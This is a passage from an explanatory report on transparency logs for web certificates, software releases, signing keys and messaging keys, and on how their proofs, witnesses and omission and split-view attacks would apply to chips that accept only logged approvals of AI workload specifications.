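The tree also cannot show that the list is complete. An approval that nobody submitted, such as a signed licence kept on a memory stick, leaves no trace in it. Twenty hashes can prove that an entry is present, but a plain log has no equally short proof that one is absent, because the entries are in order of arrival. A search service run by the operator could leave out an important result. transparency.dev therefore advises anyone checking the contents to download every entry at least once, even if they care about only a few. A separate data structure called a verifiable map can make searches checkable, but someone has to build and run it.

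Heavy traffic to a log does not mean people are checking it. In *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, an August 2025 post to a discussion group, a developer described reviewing two new programs that download certificate logs. Neither verified the signature on the checkpoint or checked that the entries matched the root. Their users apparently wanted only lists of domain names. The developer guessed that programs like these generate a large portion, maybe most, of the read traffic on certificate logs.

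## What certificate, software and key logs each make checkable

Hashes and signatures work the same way whatever a log contains, but a reader looking for wrongdoing has to know what claim each entry records and what would make that claim false. Anyone can test some of these claims, but only one particular person or company can tell whether others are false.

### Claims and the people who can refute them

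The *Claimant Model*, which accompanies Google's open-source log software Trillian, names the roles involved in checking a claim. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement, and a believer takes an action that would be a mistake if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, which usually takes knowledge that a signature check can't supply. The verifier reports false claims to an arbiter, who can act against the claimant. For a web certificate, the claimant is the certificate authority, the believer is the browser, the verifier is the domain's owner, and the arbiter is the browser's maker, who can stop the browser from trusting that authority.

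The model requires the claimant to sign the statement, so that nobody can change it and the claimant can't disown it. A reader must be able to work out the claim from the statement alone, and the claim must be falsifiable. OpenSSF's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a talk on software security, mocks unfalsifiable claims with the example "Vim is Better than Emacs", a comparison of two text editors, and asks who is verifying it.

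Some claims have several parts, and each part needs a verifier. In Trillian's example, a claimant gives someone a number and claims that it is prime and that nobody else has received it. Anyone can test whether the number is prime, but to check that nobody else has received it, a verifier has to see every number the claimant has issued.

A believer can wait for a verifier's answer, or act first and rely on the verifier to catch a false claim later. Browsers act first, since they can't hold up a web page until the site's owner inspects the certificate. Acting first works only if the verifier eventually learns of every statement that a believer relied on. Logs provide this guarantee, which the claimant model can't provide by itself.

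### Certificate Transparency

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency in response to DigiNotar and other breaches. Laurie and colleagues wanted a remedy that browsers could adopt gradually and that would work for every website without slowing it down. They also wanted to avoid adding a new party that everyone must trust or leaving decisions to users, who don't understand certificate warnings.

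These requirements ruled out several alternatives. Pins, one of which had exposed the DigiNotar certificate, last for a set period, so if a site's owner loses the key, the site stops working until the pin expires. Notary services scan the web and report whether they have seen a certificate before, but a certificate may be unfamiliar only because the site has just renewed it. Another scheme lets a domain's owner publish which authorities may issue certificates for it. Authorities are supposed to check this record before issuing one, but Laurie and colleagues point out that a malicious or subverted authority won't.

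With logging, authorities still issue certificates as before. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, Google launched the first log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates its web crawler had found. In 2018, Chrome and Apple began trusting new certificates only if they were logged.

Each log entry contains its type, the certificate, and the chain of certificates that connects it to a root authority. The certificate gives the domain names, the site's public key, the issuer, a serial number and the dates of validity. The protocol that Laurie and colleagues published in 2013 requires the log to keep the whole chain, so that an authority can't avoid blame by submitting only part of it. The log must also refuse certificates that don't lead to a root it recognises, because otherwise anyone could fill it with junk.

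Authorities usually log a precertificate before issuing the final certificate. The precertificate has the same content plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. Under the protocol, signing a false precertificate counts as issuing a false certificate, so an authority can't excuse itself by saying it never issued the final one.

A certificate implies that the authority had the domain owner's permission to vouch for the key. In practice, the authority tests whether the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular file on the website. The log entry doesn't record this test, so the owner can't tell from it what the authority did, but does know whether anyone in the organisation ordered the certificate. If an attacker takes over a site for an hour and passes the test, the owner can identify the certificate as false even though the authority may have followed its procedure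 correctly.

Logs let outsiders find other kinds of fault. Log data showed that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates, according to Certificate Transparency, and browsers later stopped trusting it. Logs also help domain owners supervise their own staff. In 2016, Facebook said that Certificate Transparency had helped it detect a breach of its internal policy.

In July 2026, Cloudflare counted 5.51 billion entries in its Nimbus2026 log, which was growing by about 14.6 million entries a day, and 3.52 billion eligible certificates that were missing from it. A domain owner who read only Nimbus2026 would have missed almost two in five of the eligible certificates that Cloudflare knew about. Treitz describes commercial monitors that scan logs for customers and alert them when a certificate matches one of their domain names.

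### Official software releases

Binary transparency applies the same idea to programs. Google introduced it for the operating system of its Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). The log covers factory images, which are complete copies of the operating system, for the Pixel 6 and later models. Each entry has two fields, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*. The build fingerprint is a line of text that identifies the Android version and the device, and the VBMeta digest is a hash of the data the phone uses to check its software at start-up. Google claims that each logged image is official.

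An owner can check a phone by hand, following Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*:

1. Connect the phone to a computer and read its build fingerprint and VBMeta digest.
2. Put the two values together in the format of a log entry.
3. Run a program that checks the entry's inclusion proof against the published checkpoint. The program prints "OK" if the image is in the log and "FAILURE" if it isn't.

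The phone supplies both values in the first step, so compromised software could perhaps report the values of a genuine image. Google offers a longer procedure for people who want the highest confidence.

In 2026, Google extended logging to its own Android apps and to Mainline modules, parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a digital signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". Someone who steals a signing key can produce a signature, and so can an employee who signs an internal test build. If a Google-signed app from after 1 May 2026 is missing from the log, Google promises that it did not intend to release that app. Logging is separate from signing, so a thief with only the signing key can't add a log entry.

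Each app entry has four fields: the file's hash, the hash type, the app's package name and its version number. Google says it had logged 1,797,152 entries when it archived the first app log and started a replacement in the third quarter of 2026.

Google states that anyone with a copy of an app can verify the claim. They can hash the file and check whether Google logged it, but only Google knows whether it meant to log it. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* separates these questions using an imaginary phone maker, PhoneCo, which makes three claims about its updates. PhoneCo's security team checks the first two, that each hash matches an update the company made and that no version number appears twice. For the third, that the update works correctly and has no known weaknesses, an outside security company looks for malware.

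Google says that it audits the code of each Pixel release before logging it, and that an owner who finds an image in the log can therefore trust that it passed. Neither field of the entry contains evidence of the audit. Logs can also contain mistakes, such as entry 39 in an earlier log of Google's system apps, a test entry that somebody added in error. The consistency proofs are much better evidence that nobody can hide malicious entries than the survival of this one entry, which Google presents as proof but which is weak evidence. Because such mistakes stay in the log, readers may need something else, in this case a list of errata, to know which entries count.

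*Binaries Under Doormats*, by a Google author writing as davek, extends the argument to updates compelled by a secret court order, and claims that full binary transparency makes it infeasible to distribute them covertly. This holds for an update missing from the log, provided somebody checks. If the order also required the update to be logged, the log would gain one more entry with a hash, a name and a version number. Google splits some apps into separate files and logs those too, so one version can have several legitimate hashes and an extra one need not look suspicious. Investigators would need the file itself to find out what the update did.

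### Programs that outsiders can rebuild

Reproducible builds give outsiders a stronger test. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the binary file that a device runs. Two binaries compiled from the same source normally differ because of small details, such as the time of compilation. If developers remove those differences and specify the exact tools, anyone can compile the public source and should get an identical file with the same hash.

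According to transparency.dev, each entry in the log for USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, identifies the exact version of the source code, the tools that built it and the hash of the result. Anyone can repeat the build without the developers' help, and a different hash would refute the entry. The log also holds a signature, so the owner of the release key can watch for releases that nobody in the project made.

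A successful rebuild shows only that the binary came from that source. If the source contains a backdoor, the rebuilt file will too, but reviewers can search the source for it. Google's log entries for apps don't identify source code, so the log doesn't support this test. The messaging app Signal has reproducible builds for Android, according to davek, but Apple's app rules make them impossible on iPhones. The log for the Go programming language supports a narrower test. Anyone can check that no version of a software module has two hashes.

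### Signing keys and developer identities

Sigsum is a log design for recording any use of a signing key. Möller, of the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik, lists three fields in each entry: a 32-byte checksum of the signed data, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature. Entries have no name, version number or description, and submitters can't insert their own text, which stops people from using the log to publish illegal or offensive material. A sample proof from April 2025 comes from a log with 5,057 entries, about a millionth as many as Cloudflare's certificate log. Besides software updates, Möller suggests using Sigsum to record emergency access to systems.

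Sigsum's *Claimant model*, from an early version of the project, states the claim that the data has a given hash and that nobody except the publisher produced it. Only the publisher can verify this. A publisher who signed three releases this year and finds four entries under its key knows that someone else has used the key, but an outsider who sees the same entries has no reason to suspect this. If approvers of AI chip rules used such a log, each could detect the theft of its own key, but readers would see only a hash of each approval.

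Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, lets developers sign programs without guarding a key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as email. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and expires within minutes. The developer's software signs the program, sends a record of the signature to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and discards the key. The certificate will usually have expired before anyone installs the program, so a trusted timestamp shows that the signing took place while it was valid.

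A Rekor entry combines the identity, the certificate and the signature. According to transparency.dev, only the identity's owner can verify that a signature was made on their behalf. A developer who finds a release signed under her email address on a day when she released nothing can conclude that someone has broken into her account, or into Sigstore. The security firm Trail of Bits, which published *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), has been preparing monitoring software that alerts package publishers to such signatures. It is meant for people who publish through PyPI and npm, the main public collections of Python and JavaScript packages, both of which support Sigstore's signed attestations.

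A developer who deliberately publishes malware under her own account also makes a valid Rekor entry. The entry is accurate because it records only that she signed the file. It contains no judgement of the program's quality and no evidence that anyone reviewed it.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper version of the log, built from static tiles. Developers often sign attestations, statements about matters such as how they built a program. Sigstore explains that the new version no longer receives the whole attestation and instead uses an entry type based on hashes. A monitor can still see that an identity signed something, but must get the attestation elsewhere to read it. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which explains the company's own use of the log, says every such signature goes into Rekor "so that a signature cannot be produced and then hidden", but this is true only where the recipient's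 software requires a log entry.

### Encryption keys

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage encrypt messages with the recipient's public key, which the sender's phone gets from the company. If the company or an intruder in its systems sent Bob a false key for Alice, whoever held the matching private key could read his messages to her. Alice and Bob can rule this out by comparing codes on their phones in person, but doing this for every contact is impractical. Key transparency makes the company commit publicly to which key is Alice's current one. Alice is well placed to check this, because her phone has a record of the keys it has made.

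A plain log is not enough to show that a key is current, because it has no short proof that a newer entry is absent. Suppose Alice registered one key in 2023 and another in 2025 after losing her phone. The company could send Bob the old key with a valid inclusion proof, and Bob would have no sign of the newer one. He needs a verifiable map, a Merkle tree in which each user has one fixed position. A short proof can then show what the tree holds at Alice's position, or that the position is empty. Because the map changes whenever someone registers a key, the company also needs to log each new root, which stops it from rewriting earlier versions of the map.

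CONIKS, which Marcela Melara and colleagues published in 2015, combined the two. It worked as follows:

1. The company calculates Alice's position from her username, using a function that needs the company's secret key but has a result that others can check. Outsiders therefore can't test guessed usernames against the tree.
2. At that position it stores a commitment, a hash that fixes Alice's key without revealing it to people who haven't looked her up.
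3. At regular intervals, called epochs, it signs the tree's new root along with a hash of the previous signed root.
4. When Bob looks up Alice, his phone receives her key and checks the proof against the current root.
5. Alice's phone looks up her own entry in every epoch and raises an alarm if it finds a key that she didn't register.

The fifth step is demanding because the company could insert a false key for one epoch and restore the real one in the next. SEEMless, a 2019 design, kept successive versions of each key in the tree, so a phone could check its owner's key history in one go. According to *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers at Cloudflare and WhatsApp, SEEMless's successor, Parakeet, made the approach practical on a large scale in 2023, and the logs of WhatsApp, iMessage and the email service Proton date from the same period.

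WhatsApp's version, the Auditable Key Directory, aims to publish a new root every 30 seconds. Cloudflare audits it, checking that the epochs are unique and in order and that each change to the map follows the rules. Cloudflare sees no names, phone numbers or public keys, so it can't tell whether a key belongs to a particular person. Galicer and colleagues describe an incident in which the directory stopped publishing new roots. The backlog made the proofs six times larger, more than Cloudflare had planned for, and Cloudflare resumed signing only after engineers fixed the problem. They report that neither the directory nor the auditor was corrupted.

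Apple's Contact Key Verification is an optional iMessage feature. The phone checks contacts' keys against Apple's log and warns the user of a mismatch, and two people can also compare codes directly. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on key transparency in 2023. As of 2025 the group was still developing its standard, and Galicer and colleagues counted four families of design. They said there were so few auditors partly because of this variety, a shortage of expertise and the cost of auditing a very large service.

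### Approved specifications

An approved specification for AI chips would only partly fit the claimant model. If each log entry held the specification, a serial number, an expiry date and the approvers' signatures, each approver could refute a claim that it had signed, and any reader could find two entries with the same serial number. A new version of the proof checker would be easier to verify, since outsiders could rebuild it from a few hundred lines of public code and compare the hashes.

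The chip would also rely on the claim that work meeting the specification is safe to run. A single harmful program that met the specification would disprove this claim, but nobody can refute it from their own records, as a domain owner can with a certificate. The approvers would be judging their own decision, a company whose work the rule blocks has a reason to find fault with it, and a state that benefits from a loophole has a reason to keep quiet. PhoneCo could hire a security company to look for malware, but no established profession yet examines formal rules for AI workloads. A browser maker can stop trusting a certificate authority, but under the flexHEG update process only the approvers can replace a rule, so they would be both claimants and arbiters.

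| Log | Fields of an entry | Claim | Who can refute it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Entry type, certificate, chain to a root | The domain's owner authorised this certificate | The domain's owner | 5.51 billion entries in one log, July 2026 |
| Pixel images | Build fingerprint, VBMeta digest | This is an official Google image | Google | Factory images for the Pixel 6 and later |
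| Google's Android apps | File hash, hash type, package name, version | Google meant to release this file | Google | 1.8 million entries in the first log |
| USB Armory firmware | Source version, build tools, binary hash | This binary comes from this source | Anyone who repeats the build | Firmware for one small computer |
| Sigsum | Checksum, hash of public key, signature | The key's owner signed this data | The key's owner | 5,057 entries in a sample from 2025 |
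| Sigstore's Rekor | Identity, certificate, signature | The identity's owner signed this file | The identity's owner | Supports attestations on PyPI and npm |
| WhatsApp's key directory | Root of the key map for each epoch | The map gives each user's current key | Each user, for their own key | A new root every 30 seconds, by design |
| Specification approvals for AI chips (hypothetical) | Specification, serial number, expiry date, signatures | Work that meets this specification is safe to run | No obvious party | None yet |

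## Devices that refuse a signature without proof of logging

A log constrains an authority only if the devices that act on its signatures reject anything that isn't in the log. Otherwise, an approver could hide a harmful specification by not sending it to the log, and a chip that checked only the approvers' signatures would still accept it.

Browsers already reject website certificates that lack evidence of logging. The strength of this check depends on the evidence a device requires. Browsers currently accept a log operator's promise to add the certificate soon, while the download tool for Go software packages requires an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is already in the log. Browser makers are also preparing for Merkle Tree Certificates, in which proof of logging replaces the authority's signature on each individual certificate.

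### A promise to log the certificate

When an authority submits a precertificate, the log operator replies with a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. Treitz explains that the SCT contains the submission time and the operator's identity, and that the operator's signature also covers the certificate's contents, so nobody can move an SCT from one certificate to another. By issuing the SCT, the operator promises to add the certificate to the log within the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours. The delay lets operators reply at once and add entries in batches. The authority usually copies the SCTs into the final certificate, so browsers don't have to contact the log to get them.

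Treitz read the major browsers' policies and tested the browsers. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Brave require SCTs from two different operators. A certificate valid for more than 180 days needs a third SCT, which can come from either operator. Chrome and Firefox trust seven operators and Safari trusts eight. The browser makers distribute the logs' public keys in a list, because a browser that got a log's key from a logged certificate would have to trust the log before it could check the log's signatures.

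An attacker who controls one authority and two log operators can exploit this system with what Treitz calls an omission attack:

1. The authority signs a false certificate for google.com.
2. Each of the two operators signs an SCT for it, and neither adds it to a log.
3. The victim's browser verifies the authority's signature and both SCTs, and opens the imitation site.
4. Google's staff read both logs every day and find nothing.

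Even with honest operators, browsers can accept a certificate for up to a day before any monitor can see it.

After 24 hours, an SCT without a matching log entry is evidence that the log operator broke its promise. But the SCT is in the victim's browser, and the people reading the logs don't know it exists. The browser could ask the log for an inclusion proof, but none of the browsers Treitz could assess does this. The request would tell the operator which website the user was visiting and take extra time.

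### Who takes the blame for a missing entry

In September 2026, Treitz and Robert Künnemann published a formal analysis of who can be held accountable in such cases. They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. Their model describes what each party can do as a set of rules, and Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates a stated property. It either finds an attack or proves that none exists, for any number of participants. The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, block and invent messages. It can also take over authorities, log operators and monitors, but can't break signatures or hashes. The proofs took about five hours of computing, and six of them needed some manual guidance.

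The property was the strict form of accountability described earlier, in which the evidence must identify every party at fault and nobody else. Wrótniak and colleagues had already proved by hand that Certificate Transparency provides accountability, but Treitz objects that their definition guarantees, at most, that one responsible party can be found.

Plain Certificate Transparency fails the stricter definition. Analysis in Tamarin showed that a corrupt operator can hide the false certificate from an honest monitor, so nobody is blamed. The property holds for any one certificate if at least one of the operators logging it is honest, because that operator's log will contain the entry. But the attacker chooses which two operators to use, so if a browser trusts seven operators, at least six must be honest or unwilling to collude, and if it trusts eight, at least seven must be.

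Chrome has a partial remedy called SCT auditing. If a user opts in, the browser sends a random selection of the certificates it receives, with their SCTs, to a monitor run by Google, which checks whether the logs contain them. Treitz proves that with this check the log operators no longer need to be honest, provided the monitor is honest and knows which certificates are genuine. The uploaded certificate carries the authority's signature, and the SCTs carry the operators' signatures. The monitor can therefore prove that the authority signed a false certificate, and separately that the operators left it out of their logs, without the operators' cooperation.

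Gossip, an academic proposal, would have browsers share the checkpoints they have seen but not the certificates. If an operator then showed the monitor a tree that did not extend a browser's checkpoint, the monitor could prove that the operator had cheated. But a checkpoint contains only a size and a root hash, so the monitor can't see the hidden certificate or tell whether the authority signed anything false. A dishonest operator could even cause an alarm about a genuine certificate. Identifying a dishonest authority therefore still depends on honest operators.

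| System | Who must be honest for the right parties to get the blame | Can a monitor catch a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outside validator who checks each one with the site's owner | Not applicable |
| Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the log operators | No |
| With gossip | The monitor and the log operators | Yes |
| With SCT auditing | The monitor | Yes |
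| With SCT auditing and signed receipts | Nobody | Yes |

Treitz added the receipts in the last row to deal with a monitor that receives a false certificate and ignores it. The monitor would have to sign for what it received, so the site's owner could later prove the monitor's negligence. Treitz presents this as a demonstration, not a worked-out proposal.

Auditing protects only the connections that Chrome samples. If Chrome audits a certificate with probability *p* and the attacker shows false certificates to *n* participating users, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, an attack on the scale of DigiNotar's, involving 298,140 addresses, would almost certainly be detected, but an attack on ten people would be detected 0.1% of the time. Auditing also gives Google part of the browsing history of everyone who opts in.

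AI chips would create a further problem. Relying on reports from browsers makes sense because a web user under attack wants someone to find out. The operator of a data centre with a secretly approved specification might be part of the secret, and could block the chips' reports because it controls everything that leaves the building. Inspectors might notice if a chip they knew about failed to report, but not if the chip was hidden from them. The chip therefore needs to check the evidence of logging itself before it acts on the approval.

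### A proof that travels with the signature

The chip could check this evidence offline if the approval arrived in a bundle with everything needed to prove that it was in the log. The bundle would contain the approval and its signatures, its position in the log, an inclusion proof and a recent signed checkpoint. The device would then do the following:

1. Verify the approvers' signatures on the approval.
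2. Verify the log operator's signature on the checkpoint, along with the required number of cosignatures from witnesses.
3. Compute the root hash from the approval and the inclusion proof, and compare it with the root in the checkpoint.
4. Check the consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted to the new one.
5. Accept the approval and save the new checkpoint.

This prevents the omission attack, because the approval has to be in a signed tree before any device accepts it. The log operator could still sign one tree for a particular device and show everyone else another, which is why the second step includes witnesses. The authority also has to wait for the next checkpoint before its approval can take effect, but if the log signs one every few seconds, the delay is negligible for a rule that might last months.

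The bundles would be small. For the log of 40 million AI chip licences described earlier, the 26-hash inclusion proof and a consistency proof of at most 27 hashes would together take up to 1,696 bytes. The checkpoint and four ordinary 64-byte signatures, one from the operator and three from witnesses, would bring the total to about 2 kilobytes. Quantum-resistant signatures would raise it to about 11 kilobytes. That would be a burden for a website that sends the data to every visitor, but it hardly matters for a chip that receives a new licence every three months.

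Go's download tool has checked for log entries by default since 2019. Google runs a log called the checksum database, which records a hash for each published version of a software module. The first time a project uses a given version, the tool hashes the download and looks up the version's log entry. It checks the inclusion proof and confirms that the log extends the last checkpoint saved on that computer. If the hashes differ or a proof fails, it refuses the module. Otherwise it saves the hash in a project file, so later builds can check the module without contacting the log.

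The log, rather than a signature from the author, determines which files belong to each version of a Go module, so an attacker can't send one developer an altered copy while everyone else gets the original. Users can turn the check off, and companies routinely do so for private modules whose names they don't want to send to Google.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies a similar rule to servers. An iPhone can send an AI request to Apple's data centres when the request needs more computing power than the phone has. Apple announced in 2024 that the phone would encrypt the request only for servers that could prove they were running software listed in a public, append-only log. Hardware in the server provides the proof by signing a measurement of the software the server has loaded. If Apple, or a government pressuring Apple, installed altered software to read one person's requests, the phone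 would not send them unless Apple had also logged the altered version.

This is close to what a proof-checking chip would need, since hardware measurements and a public log together determine whether the system can be used. But Apple also writes the phone software that enforces this rule, so a doctored update could remove the rule. The log entry for a software image can also become public before the image itself. Apple promised to publish the images for inspection within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if the relevant updates were already available.

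### Certificates that exist only in a log

With Certificate Transparency, the authority signs a certificate and adds evidence of logging. Post-quantum signatures, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, would make both much larger. A current signature can be as short as 64 bytes, but one made with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-44 takes 2,420. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the authority's signature and two SCTs would take 7,260 bytes, compared with 192 for the shortest current ones. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that the initial exchange between browser and website would exceed 10 kilobytes and that about 5% of connections would fail.

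Benjamin and colleagues propose Merkle Tree Certificates as a solution. The authority first logs a certificate and then signs the log:

1. The authority checks the application and adds an entry to its own log. The entry holds a hash of the site's public key in place of the key itself.
2. It signs a checkpoint, and by doing so certifies that it issued every entry in the tree. It also signs smaller trees that cover only the latest entries, which keeps the inclusion proofs short.
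3. Other organisations check that the log has only grown. Some of them also keep a complete copy. They then add their cosignatures.
4. The authority combines the site's details, the inclusion proof and the cosignatures into a certificate.

The authority does not sign individual certificates. Anyone who stole its key would have to build a tree and sign that, and a browser that required cosignatures would still reject the result unless another organisation had also signed the tree.

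The website can later obtain a smaller version of its certificate without any signatures. The authority periodically marks a checkpoint as a landmark, and browsers receive the landmark's hashes in the background, with the cosignatures already checked. In place of signatures, the smaller version carries an inclusion proof leading to one of those hashes. An up-to-date browser then needs one signature, one public key and one inclusion proof (InfoQ, 2025). That signature is the website's own and proves that it holds the private key.

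The table uses Benjamin and colleagues' size estimates for a large authority that signs a checkpoint every two seconds and creates a landmark every hour. It leaves out the website's own key and signature, which are the same in each case.

| Evidence sent with the certificate | ML-DSA-44 signatures | Inclusion proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate with two SCTs | 3 | None | 7,260 bytes |
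| Merkle Tree Certificate with two cosignatures | 2 | 12 hashes, 384 bytes | 5,224 bytes |
| Merkle Tree Certificate using a landmark | 0 | 23 hashes, 736 bytes | 736 bytes |

The version with cosignatures is only about 2 kilobytes smaller than an ordinary certificate, so most of the saving depends on browsers having up-to-date landmarks.

Google's Chrome team has committed to this design. *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, which Google published in February 2026, says Chrome has no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures on public websites. The rollout has three phases. The first, a trial with Cloudflare in which an ordinary certificate backs up every connection, was already under way. Ahmed's *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* put the trial's size at about 1,000 certificates. In the second phase,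 planned for the first quarter of 2027, Google intends to invite experienced log operators to help issue the first public Merkle Tree Certificates. In the third phase, planned for the third quarter, it intends to open a new list of trusted authorities that supports only these certificates.

DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, sets out Chrome's provisional rules. A certificate with signatures would need one signature from the authority and one from a mirror run by a different organisation. Most certificates would last no more than 47 days, with seven days strongly encouraged. Authorities would at first have to run mirrors that all other authorities could use, because few organisations have had a reason to run logs voluntarily. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, announced that applications to a test version would open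 in July 2026 and that this version would enforce the same two-signature rule.

ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, also supports the design, and Tech Times dates the Let's Encrypt roadmap to 3 June 2026. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's new authority has applied to join the lists of four browser makers and vendors. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple has added a rule requiring three cosignatures and seven-day validity. With three ML-DSA-44 signatures and the 384-byte proof, a certificate would carry 7,644 bytes of evidence, slightly more than an ordinary one.

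A Merkle Tree Certificate has to be in a tree, because it consists largely of a proof that it is. Google claims it is "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree", but whether the tree is public depends on the cosignatures. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a dishonest authority could show browsers one log and monitors another, or refuse to publish some entries. If a browser required only the authority's own signature, the authority could build a secret tree with a single false certificate in it. The proposed standard allows applications that don't require transparency to accept the authority's signature alone.

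An attacker would have to control an authority and one mirror under Chrome's two-signature rule, compared with an authority and two log operators under Certificate Transparency. DeBlasio expects the new system to offer "a similar level of transparency", partly because authorities must also publish their own logs, but that requirement adds little protection when the authority is the attacker. If Apple's three cosignatures come from separate organisations, an attacker would again have to control three organisations.

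A chip could accept approvals in the same form. The approvers would add a new specification to their log and jointly sign a checkpoint, and the chip would accept the specification only if it had an entry under a properly cosigned root. A signature on the specification itself would do nothing, so a thief with the approvers' keys could not skip the log. The web design's limits on how long entries are kept would be unsuitable, because investigators might want to examine an approved AI specification years later. To save storage, web authorities can remove entries that expired long ago, and Chrome's test rules require them to keep entries for only 14 days after expiry.

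### What the device must store, and how to deceive it

To verify a bundle, a device needs the log's public key, the witnesses' public keys and the number of cosignatures to require. It should also store the size and root hash of the last checkpoint it accepted, about 40 bytes in total. A browser that accepts landmarks needs more storage. If certificates last seven days and a new landmark is added every hour, up to 169 landmarks can be active at a time, with at most two hashes each, so the browser stores up to 338 hashes, or 10,816 bytes, for each authority.

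Browsers can also store a list of ranges of revoked log entries. A Merkle Tree Certificate's serial number includes the entry's position in the log, so a browser maker can block, say, entries 500 to 510 without knowing what they contain. Benjamin and colleagues suggest doing this when an authority publishes consistent checkpoints but withholds some of the entries. For AI chips, the other approvers could use such a list to block an approval if they knew its position in the log but couldn't read it, as long as they could get the new list to the chip.

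The simplest way to deceive a device is to cut it off from new information. Suppose a chip last saw the log at 1,000 entries, and entry 1,001 withdraws a faulty specification. If the operator never delivers a checkpoint that includes this entry, the chip's stored checkpoint still has valid signatures, and the chip keeps using the faulty specification. If the chip saves the last tree size, it can reject an older log of 900 entries, but it still can't tell that the log has grown past 1,000.

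An attacker who also had the log's key and enough witness keys could add a harmful approval as entry 1,001 in a version of the log shown only to the isolated chip. As with the regulators in Ottawa and Seoul, every proof would pass, and the attack would go unnoticed until someone compared the chip's checkpoint with the public one.

A device's protection also depends on what it does when it has no proof. A browser without recent landmarks loses no protection, because the website can send a certificate with cosignatures. The Go tool stops if it can't reach the checksum database and has no saved hash for the module. But browsers have often continued connecting when a server that lists withdrawn certificates failed to respond, so an attacker who could impersonate a site could usually block that check as well. A chip that accepted unlogged approvals whenever the log was unreachable would have the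 same weakness, because its operator could disconnect it.

To catch a chip that is out of date, the designers could require a checkpoint with a recent timestamp from the witnesses. A long time limit would give an operator more time to hide a withdrawal from the chip, but with a short one, an outage of the log or the witnesses could lock every chip. Expiry dates on flexHEG updates and licences involve the same trade-off.

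### Changing the list of trusted logs

A device can't rely on the same log keys forever. Certificate logs are deliberately short-lived, since each one contains only certificates that expire within a set period and can close once that period has passed. Browser makers therefore keep changing their lists of trusted logs. They could choose different logs from one another, but a website usually doesn't know which browser a visitor uses when it sends a certificate, and Chrome is too popular to ignore. Treitz concludes that Google essentially decides which logs the whole web relies on, including some it runs itself.

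According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*, some app developers had used third-party libraries that downloaded Chrome's list and rejected any certificate without suitable SCTs. Google doesn't permit this use, and its updates to the list had caused several serious breakdowns in such apps. When it tried to withdraw an older version of the list, many more apps stopped working. Google therefore froze the copies that these libraries download and stopped adding new logs to them.

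As the logs on the frozen lists close, developers will no longer be able to get the SCTs that old apps require. Google says this will affect certificates that expire on or after 1 January 2027 for the older list and 1 July 2027 for the newer one. An app that still enforced the rule would then refuse to connect even to its own company's servers.

As a last resort, Google decided to add two imitation logs to the frozen lists. These record nothing, and Google has published their private keys so that developers can make their own SCTs. Anyone else can use the keys too, and Google acknowledges that any certificate can therefore pass the check in these apps without being in a real log. The apps would still verify two signatures and reject certificates without them, but the check would no longer provide protection.

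Google also planned deliberate interruptions between 1 July and 1 November 2026 to warn developers it could not otherwise reach. For up to four hours at a time, and at most once every two weeks, the lists would contain only the imitation logs. Google advises developers to remove the libraries and leave the checks to the phone's operating system, whose makers can keep the list up to date.

AI chips could face the same choice. If engineers built the log keys permanently into a chip, it would stop accepting new approvals when the last of those logs closed, creating pressure to provide a way around the check. If the list of trusted logs could change, whoever controlled the changes could add a fake log and get the chip to accept secret approvals. Changing the list is therefore as powerful as approving a new specification, and should need at least as many signatures. The chip could also require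 proof that a change had been in one of its existing trusted logs for, say, 30 days before it took effect. Approvers would then have to start replacing a log well before it closed, and if every trusted log failed at once, they would have nowhere to record a replacement.

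## Split views and the witnesses meant to stop them

A chip that requires proof of logging still depends on the log's signed checkpoint. A log operator, or a thief with the operator's key, can sign two different trees and give each one to a different audience, as with the regulators in Ottawa and Seoul. Engineers call this a split view, and the main defence is for independent witnesses to sign checkpoints too.

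### The attack step by step

Suppose a public log of AI chip approvals has 1,000 entries. An attacker has enough approvers' keys to sign a harmful specification, controls the log's signing key, and can decide what data reaches one chip.

1. The attacker signs the harmful specification with the approvers' keys.
2. The attacker extends the log in two ways. Entry 1,001 is an ordinary licence in the public tree and the harmful specification in the hidden tree.
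3. The attacker signs a checkpoint for each tree. Both checkpoints give a size of 1,001, but the root hashes differ.
4. The chip receives the specification, the hidden tree's checkpoint, an inclusion proof and a consistency proof. Every check passes, because the specification is in the hidden tree and the hidden tree does extend the 1,000 entries the chip already knew about.
5. Monitors receive the public tree. They download all 1,001 entries, recompute the root and confirm that the log has only grown.

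*CertLedger* (2018), a proposal to move certificate records to a blockchain, describes the same attack on websites. Neither the monitors nor the victim's browser detects it, because the monitors receive proofs only from the genuine tree and the browser only from the fake one.

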